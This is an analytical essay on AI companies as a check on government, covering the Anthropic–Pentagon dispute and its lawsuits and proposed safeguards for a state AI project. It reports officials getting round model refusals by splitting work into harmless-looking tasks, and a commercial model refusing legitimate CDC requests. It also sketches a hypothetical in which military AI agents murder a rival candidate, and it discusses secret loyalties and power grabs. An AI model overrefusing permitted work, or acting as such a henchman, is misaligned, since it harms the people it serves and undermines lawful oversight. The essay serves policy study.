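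Trained refusals do not have this weakness, because the model can refuse even when nobody from the company is watching. However, Hall's tests showed that officials could get round refusals by dividing a project into harmless-looking tasks. An agency with the model's weights could also retrain it.

Staff are harder to control because the government cannot easily force skilled researchers to stay. Their power will shrink if AI takes over their work, whoever owns the company.

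### Accident, profit and rivals

Technology companies gained the power to restrain governments by accident, because people stored much of their personal information with them, and a change in technology or business could take that power away. But the check can still work, and governments should recognize what they would lose by removing it.

A more serious objection is that companies resist when it is good for business. Apple markets its phones as private, so its fight with the FBI also advertised them. In 2006 Google refused to give the US government its users' search queries days before it launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that the refusal was meant to repair its reputation. The Nation's *The Internet Giants Oppose Surveillance—but Only When the Government Does it* points out that companies calling for limits on the NSA were profiting from collecting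 personal data.

AI developers also have a weaker profit motive to resist the state. Apple was protecting the people who bought its phones. When a developer sells a model to an intelligence agency, the agency is the customer, and the people it watches may have no connection with the company. Employees, investors and other customers may still object, but the developer risks less by ignoring them.

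Competition also weakens a company's refusal more when the government wants an AI model than when it wants user data, because a model is easier to replace. Google's resistance to a government demand in 2006 protected some of its users' data even though Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar demands. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein argues that if Anthropic refuses, the government will simply get AI without Anthropic's limits from someone else.

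Suppose each company has an 80% chance of refusing a particular use, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them refuse is 51% with three companies and 13% with nine. Refusal is therefore a weak check when there are many developers, although a government that has to switch suppliers may lose time, get a worse model or attract publicity.

Rozenshtein's original theory still applies well to the user conversations that AI companies hold. An agency that wants someone's conversations with ChatGPT cannot get them from Google, so OpenAI's resistance can make a difference as long as the company is independent.

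### An unelected veto

Company executives have no democratic mandate to decide what an elected government may do. Rozenshtein accepts that companies may choose their customers, but he would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then decide which missions it could fly. He also imagines an AI supplier refusing to support a future president's asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Such refusals might infuriate people who welcome Anthropic's limits.

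Some critics of government surveillance dislike the arrangement too. The writer Cory Doctorow (2023) complains that the "imperial fiat" of technology companies has replaced privacy laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that people's privacy should not depend on what companies are willing to do. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the rules for military AI, because only legislation would still apply after a change of supplier or president.

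This is a strong argument for legislation, but Congress has not passed such rules, and a company's refusal may be useful in the meantime. A refusal also leaves elected officials free to hire someone else or change the law. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed that an American warrant did not cover them. The refusal delayed the government, but Congress made the final decision by changing the law in 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. Officials would have much less choice if a single private company controlled all frontier AI.

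Defenders of this check compare it to a free press. Newspaper owners are also unelected and want to make money, yet their papers' reporting helps voters and legislators control the government. A check can be useful without being democratic, as long as the people who exercise it cannot govern.

However, the press needs only one willing publisher to expose an abuse, as Pyle's article on Army spying showed, whereas a refusal to supply AI can fail if even one company agrees to supply it. AI companies are therefore most like the press when they disclose what officials have asked them to do, since one company can do that alone. But secrecy rules often forbid such disclosures about classified work, and if the state owned the only developer, no independent company would be left to make them.

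## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the fullest test so far of whether an AI company can refuse a government. It began with a contract that suited both sides. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judgment in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

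Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. Officials could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight.

### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract.

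Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wanted the limit on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and a mistake could be fatal. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would not have met this concern, because the Pentagon considers it lawful to buy Americans' personal data. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

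Two incidents made Michael doubt that the Pentagon could rely on Anthropic. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how it had used Claude.

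When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a security risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

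### The punishment

President Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. In a social media post that called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", he told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier's products from defence systems on security grounds. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with a military contract from renting Anthropic the computers it needs to run Claude. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised this part of the order.

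The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael finished on 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. The company estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars in total in 2026.

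### The companies that replaced Anthropic

Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. However, the terms it published allow all lawful uses and refer to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons.

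If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it had just punished Anthropic for keeping. But if the terms only repeat existing law and policy, they offer much less than Anthropic wanted, because the Pentagon can change its policy. Amodei took the second view and called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge.

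The Pentagon then reached deals in May with eight other companies for its classified networks. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic. According to officials cited by MeriTalk, OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were replacing Claude on classified networks with minimal disruption.

The government still wanted Anthropic's best model. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. News reports from that month indicate that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have given it more bargaining power than one would expect from the number of willing rivals, at least while they could not match its model.

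### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic sued over both on 9 March. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed two lawsuits because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review one of the designations, but it generally could not be the first court to hear Anthropic's other claims.

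| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law used for the designation | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it does not work |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
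| Main ruling | For Anthropic on 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, on 25 September |

The first rulings showed how differently the judges saw the case. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports that in March Lin dismissed the "Orwellian notion" that the law let officials brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. The D.C. Circuit judges were more worried about interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, which they weighed against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

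### Lin's judgment

To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

The government's best answer was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished. Officials acted only when the company refused a contract term, so they argued that the refusal was their reason for acting.

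Lin found that the evidence suggested the opposite. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and gave it security clearances. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

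She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment, by punishing it without first letting it respond. A response could have corrected a mistake in Michael's memo, which relied on his fear that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government had no evidence to the contrary.

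Government lawyers then changed their argument and claimed the real danger was a sabotaged new version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. Even if the danger were real, the Pentagon would have had time to hear from Anthropic first.

Finally, Lin decided that the designation was arbitrary and broke the 2010 law, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a company that openly insists on a contract term. The law also requires the defence secretary to determine that milder measures would not work, and Lin found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered any. Under the Pentagon's rules, its intelligence chief should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it while he was negotiating the contract.

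Lin's judgment blocked the designation under the 2010 law, the ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic and the order to all agencies. The government won on one constitutional claim, because Anthropic did not persuade Lin that Trump's order exceeded his powers. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the other designation four weeks later. They read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do what the Pentagon needs, whatever the motive, and did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. They thought it did not matter that Anthropic had no remote switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

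The judges had some evidence that restrictions could interfere with government work. They found that Claude had more than once failed to do tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin's judgment describes one such case from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This case shows that a model's refusals can obstruct legitimate work, but not that Claude would fail in a military operation.

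Katsas and Rao also rejected Anthropic's complaint that it had received no warning. They thought the need for speed justified hearing from the company after the Pentagon had acted. Anthropic had since seen the Pentagon's reasons and asked Hegseth to reconsider, which he refused to do on 3 June. The judges concluded that an earlier chance to object would have made no difference.

On free speech, they found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. This conflicts with Lin's conclusion, and the differences between the two laws cannot explain the conflict, because the same First Amendment applies in both courts. The conclusions may differ partly because Lin was judging a much wider set of actions. A contract dispute might explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it cannot explain why the president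 told the Treasury to stop using Claude too, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from companies with no military use for it. Still, Hegseth publicly attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology" when he ordered the designation, so it is hard to separate his objection to the company's refusal from his objection to its views.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She interpreted "manipulate" by looking at nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate deception. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

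Her warning seems right. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, a defence secretary could treat almost any such refusal as a supply-chain risk if it might interfere with the Pentagon's work. The secretary would still need evidence for the decision, but the judges in this case accepted rather little evidence as enough.

### The request for a rehearing

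On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to hear the case again. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises its arguments. Anthropic claims that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It says the judges wrongly excused the lack of notice and ignored Hegseth's words about the company's ideology. It also points out that earlier rulings gave alleged foreign terrorist organisations a chance to respond before the government designated them, a chance Anthropic did not get.

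The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had overturned rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose at a rehearing.

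Until then, the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in Pentagon systems. Contractors can legally use it for unrelated work, but some may decide it is not worth the risk. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

### The case for the Pentagon

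The Pentagon's supporters object to giving an unelected supplier a say in lawful military decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in the institute's response to Lin's ruling, he objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

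Needing a supplier's permission is also a practical danger, because a commander cannot stop in the middle of a battle to ask for it. Katsas called the prospect of models shutting down during important operations "deeply sobering", as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Testing may not remove this danger. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to check as it would check physical equipment.

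These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed, but they are much weaker reasons for the wider punishment. The argument about opaque models also applies to every company that replaced Anthropic, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. That left only the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Anthropic's two limits also could not have stopped an operation by themselves, because they were contract terms the company had no technical means to enforce.

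### The case for Anthropic

A company that builds a model usually knows its faults better than the customer does. If Anthropic believed that Claude would make fatal mistakes in an autonomous weapon, it had good reason to refuse to sell Claude for that purpose. Its argument about surveillance is more political, because Anthropic was trying to prevent something that Congress had not prohibited. Critics of corporate power could reasonably ask who had given it that role. Anthropic replies that the law was written before AI could analyse everyone's data, and that the harm could be done before Congress updates it.

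The argument against punishing Anthropic applies whether or not its limits were wise. If the government can threaten a company's whole business because it refused a contract term and publicly explained why, other companies will be less willing to refuse terms or speak out. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A group of 38 people working in AI warned that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

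An unusually wide range of supporters filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services and employees of OpenAI and Google. Rozenshtein also filed one, although he thinks Congress should decide how the military uses AI. Someone can believe that officials should set the rules and still object when they punish a supplier for declining to sell. Thayer's organisation filed the only brief in support of the government.

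### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon and made the dispute public, but it did not preserve the two limits. Neither court considered making the Pentagon accept them. Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and do business elsewhere, which is more than the company could secure through its contract. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes even that protection less certain for companies that sell to the military. If the government had owned Anthropic, the company would have had no free-speech claim against it, and there would probably have been no lawsuit to make Michael's memo and emails public.

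The Pentagon's demand nearly spread to civilian agencies in March, when the General Services Administration drafted its clause against refusals. The agency had just cut its own ties with Anthropic. After companies objected together, the June revision was much milder, though it was still only a proposal. The companies seem to have won more from the government this way than Anthropic did by refusing alone.

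Congress may also protect companies that decline contract terms. By the end of July, a defence bill for next year contained a ban on designating American companies as supply-chain risks for doing so, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a post on LessWrong. If the final version changed only the 2010 law, the defence secretary could still designate such a company under the 2018 law, as the D.C. Circuit interpreted it.

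Even a complete ban on such punishment would protect only the company. The Pentagon could still buy Americans' data and give the work to another supplier, so the ban would not address the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to relying on companies to protect people's privacy.

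## Safeguards proposed for a government AI project

If a government took over frontier AI, there might be no independent company left to refuse its orders, so any refusal would have to come from inside the project. Researchers have proposed several ways to make that possible, including expert boards, limits on military command and AI that will not break the law. Some are meant to prevent accidents and others to stop people from seizing power, and a safeguard against one may do little against the other.

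### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, supposes that the US government has put all AGI development under its direct control, without judging whether it should. The project would have three priorities: to keep assessing how hard it is to align advanced AI, to stay willing to abandon the race, and to plan for what happens if it succeeds. Seven features would support them:

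1. Technical staff report to the project's leaders regularly, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability. Staff who think a decision is unsafe can appeal anonymously to a panel.
2. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run immediately, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it. Longer pauses need more senior approval. The president can also order a halt.
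3. A civilian board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, approves or blocks large training runs and new uses of a model inside the project.
4. An internal auditor checks that staff follow the safety rules, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A separate office tracks rival countries' progress and plans for crises such as theft of a model, threats of war or an attempted power grab by people in the project.
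6. A team at a national laboratory develops ways to verify international limits on AI, such as controls built into chips.
7. The board limits how far AI may speed up the project's own research. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

Before each major step, such as starting to train a model or giving it new permissions, staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe enough. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so following the rules would probably mean pausing.

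These features would do much more to prevent accidents than state misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the paper's scope and recommends that the board judge only technical safety, not how the government uses its AI. A president who wanted a perfectly obedient model to monitor opponents could satisfy such a board. The response to a power grab might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention, which could stop a rogue project director but might not stop a president, who commands the military.

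### Rules against a power grab

Davidson and colleagues address the president's power more directly. They propose training government AI to obey the law, to serve no party or politician, and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. They also recommend that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Human officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, or each order to a large group could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

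If a coup needs a tenth of the army's autonomous weapons and a cap limits each officer to controlling 1% of them, a plotter needs at least ten officers to cooperate. This brings back the check that singular loyalty would remove. The cap works less well if the officers copy one another or owe their jobs to the plotter.

Davidson and colleagues also propose that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, so that a secret loyalty in one developer's AI could not give anyone control of the whole force. This must include the AI used to design the weapons, because three robot manufacturers offer little protection if they all use the same model to write their software. Autonomous weapons should have an off-switch that does not depend on the model's cooperation. More tentatively, they suggest forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and leaving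 any domestic uprising to human soldiers.

Proposed safeguards for a centralised project include oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments. The legislature might have to approve senior appointments and dismissals. Legislators from all the main parties should have access to the project's strategic AI, so that the president is not the only politician it advises. If some capabilities are too dangerous to share, trusted outsiders should at least be able to see how officials use them.

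*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies more on other countries. It proposes a US-led partnership that would begin with a pilot project, expand depending on the results and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. An international agency would monitor national rules on frontier AI, and countries that broke them could not import the most advanced chips. The paper argues that an allied project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single state or a technology company.

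Allies would have influence while the project still needed their money, staff or chipmaking equipment, but much less over a finished model running in an American data centre. The partnership therefore needs rules about who can operate its models as well as who pays to build them.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever it helped their user and they expected to get away with it. The threat of prison can deter human officials from obeying illegal orders, but it does not deter AI agents.

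Their main example is set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse this order, and a law-following system would also refuse it, even from the commander-in-chief.

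Lower-level officials could also abuse AI henchmen. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, permanently damaging his sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but if an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the relevant law covers only a "person".

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress pay for government AI agents only after officials show, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. The requirement would apply to the most coercive work, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, and would cover a core of constitutional and criminal law. Engineers would have to make sure that an agent obeys the law even when nobody is watching, and that no secret phrase turns off its limits.

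More than 40 scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report several objections in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. A weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could get soldiers killed. Perfect obedience could also make rules much harsher than legislators intended, because legislators assumed that people would enforce them selectively. Some participants feared that giving AI legal duties would distract attention from its developers. The scholars did not agree on most of these questions, but few disputed that the threat of lawsuits would restrain government AI less than it restrains human officials.

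Law-following AI also permits any use that is legal. If agencies can legally buy Americans' location data, a law-following model will analyse it for them. The safeguard only addresses illegal orders, so it cannot replace better surveillance law.

### When the president and a court disagree

Presidents rarely admit that an order is illegal and are more likely to produce a legal opinion saying that it is lawful. This happened in 2026 with the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to preserve their official records. On 1 April the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, released an opinion that the Act was unconstitutional. A former general counsel of the National Archives called it "astounding", the legal site Lawfare reported. Historians and two advocacy groups sued. On 20 May Judge John Bates found the Act "likely constitutional" and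 granted a preliminary injunction, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026).

Suppose an AI agent manages the White House archive, and the president orders it to delete a month of official messages that the Act protects.

| When the president gives the order | State of the law | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| March | The Act applies and the government accepts it | Refuse |
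| April | The Justice Department calls the Act invalid, but no court has ruled | Keep the messages and refer the dispute to a court |
| After 20 May | A court has ordered the White House to comply | Refuse, unless a higher court suspends the order |

Once a court has ruled, the agent should obey the court. Otherwise a president could make almost any order lawful by having a subordinate write an opinion. The April case is harder because no court had ruled yet. The agent could predict how a court would rule, and here it would probably refuse. It could also consider which mistake would be easier to correct. If the agent keeps the messages, officials can still delete them if the president wins in court, but if it deletes them and the president loses, nobody can recover them.

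Neither method always works. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many legal questions about the executive branch never reach a court, so there may be no ruling to predict. In a battle, delay may be as irreversible as action. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that one judge with unusual views could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. They suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. Davidson and colleagues warn that if powerful AI always deferred to a committee, the committee itself could seize power.

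Congress should decide which legal authorities take priority for government AI systems before anyone uses them. A law could require the systems to follow court orders first, then clear statutes and settled rulings, and the president's interpretation only where the law is uncertain. Otherwise, the people who write the model's instructions would decide, and in a government project they would work for the president.

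A law requiring law-following AI might be unconstitutional. The president has the final say on legal interpretation within the executive branch, according to Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*. *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* (Clarke and Epps, 2025) notes that the Supreme Court has acknowledged the executive's own duty to interpret the Constitution. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress can require such AI, but they want to strengthen those arguments because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad presidential power.

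### A president who wants the safeguards gone

A fair test of these safeguards is whether they would constrain a president who appoints the project's leaders, can classify its work and is willing to use emergency powers. The table groups the safeguards by what that president would need in order to remove them.

| Needed to remove it | Safeguard | How the president might get round it instead |
|---|---|---|
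| An order | Reporting rules, audits and staff power to halt training, if they are only project policy | Appoint managers who ignore them |
| An order | A cap on the force one person directs, if it is only Pentagon policy | Promote loyal officers |
| A new law | An expert board created by Congress | Leave seats empty or dismiss members |
| A new law | Law-following AI as a condition of funding | Classify the test results or call an illegal order lawful |
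| A new law | Guaranteed access for legislators and courts | Classify the most important records |
| Other people's help | Limits trained into a model | Switch to a model without them |
| Other people's help | Control split between several suppliers | Cancel contracts until one obedient supplier remains |
| Other people's help | Allied control of chips or staff | Keep using models the project has already trained |

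Safeguards in the first group offer almost no protection against this president. Laws are much harder to remove, but a president can often stop them from working. In 2025 President Trump weakened the inspectors general and the privacy oversight board through dismissals, without any change to the laws that created them. Congress should also act before the project begins, because a president can veto later safeguards, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

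The strongest safeguards today are those that no one can remove alone. A president cannot personally retrain a model, so engineers would have to agree to do it. That protection would weaken once AI systems could do the engineers' work, unless those systems also refused to do it.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because some leaders would try to seize power only if it were easy. They also argue that a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. That argument is less reassuring after the Anthropic dispute, in which the Pentagon punished the company for keeping its terms and found other suppliers.

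### What governments have adopted by late 2026

No country has a centralised project with these safeguards, but a few of the ideas exist separately. The Pentagon buys AI from several companies, although this alone does not make them check one another. O'Keefe and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic already instructed their models to avoid illegal activity. Many countries have endorsed a political declaration that military AI should comply with the law of war, and several nuclear-armed states, including the United States, have said humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

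Members of Congress have proposed stronger limits. The Office of Senator Slotkin (2026) announced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. It would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, spy on Americans or kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation. According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would still allow AI to monitor a person in the United States if there is a legal basis specific to that person, and the defence secretary could waive the ban on autonomous killing in writing.

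The bill would do little to restrain a hostile president. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office states that the decision to launch nuclear weapons should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief". That protects against a machine starting a nuclear war, but not against a president starting one. The defence secretary, who could grant the waiver, works for the president.

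Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a broader bill in June. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) would require realistic testing and written approval from a senior Pentagon official for some uses of AI in nuclear weapons, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber operations. The written approval would at least show who was responsible, but those officials are presidential appointees too. No other senator had joined the bill when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

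The proposals with the best chance of becoming law are in the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved limits based on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that these limits offer less specific protection against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Slotkin told NOTUS that including the limits in the bill's base text was a sign of agreement between the parties. The draft would also create a single command to train autonomous forces and develop their doctrine, although other commands would use them in operations. In autumn 2026 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits into the final bill.

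### Rules inside the project and rivals outside it

Sceptics of centralisation reply that rules inside a project restrain its leaders less than outside rivals do. An official can rewrite a rule quickly, but cannot so easily remove a competing company with its own models, experts and customers. Davidson and colleagues partly agree, since they would avoid a single project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks.

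But a government can also commandeer rival companies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to reserve for the state project the computing power those companies need. This could amount to a ban on training frontier models elsewhere, even if the government bought no shares in the companies. Whether a president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

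Competing AI companies can still delay a president and make an abuse more visible. To take control of several companies, a president has to issue orders to each of them, and their lawyers can go to court while their staff resign or talk to reporters. A president who already controls the only project can avoid all of this. An American president would find it harder to commandeer companies abroad, but the only leading developers outside the United States are in China.
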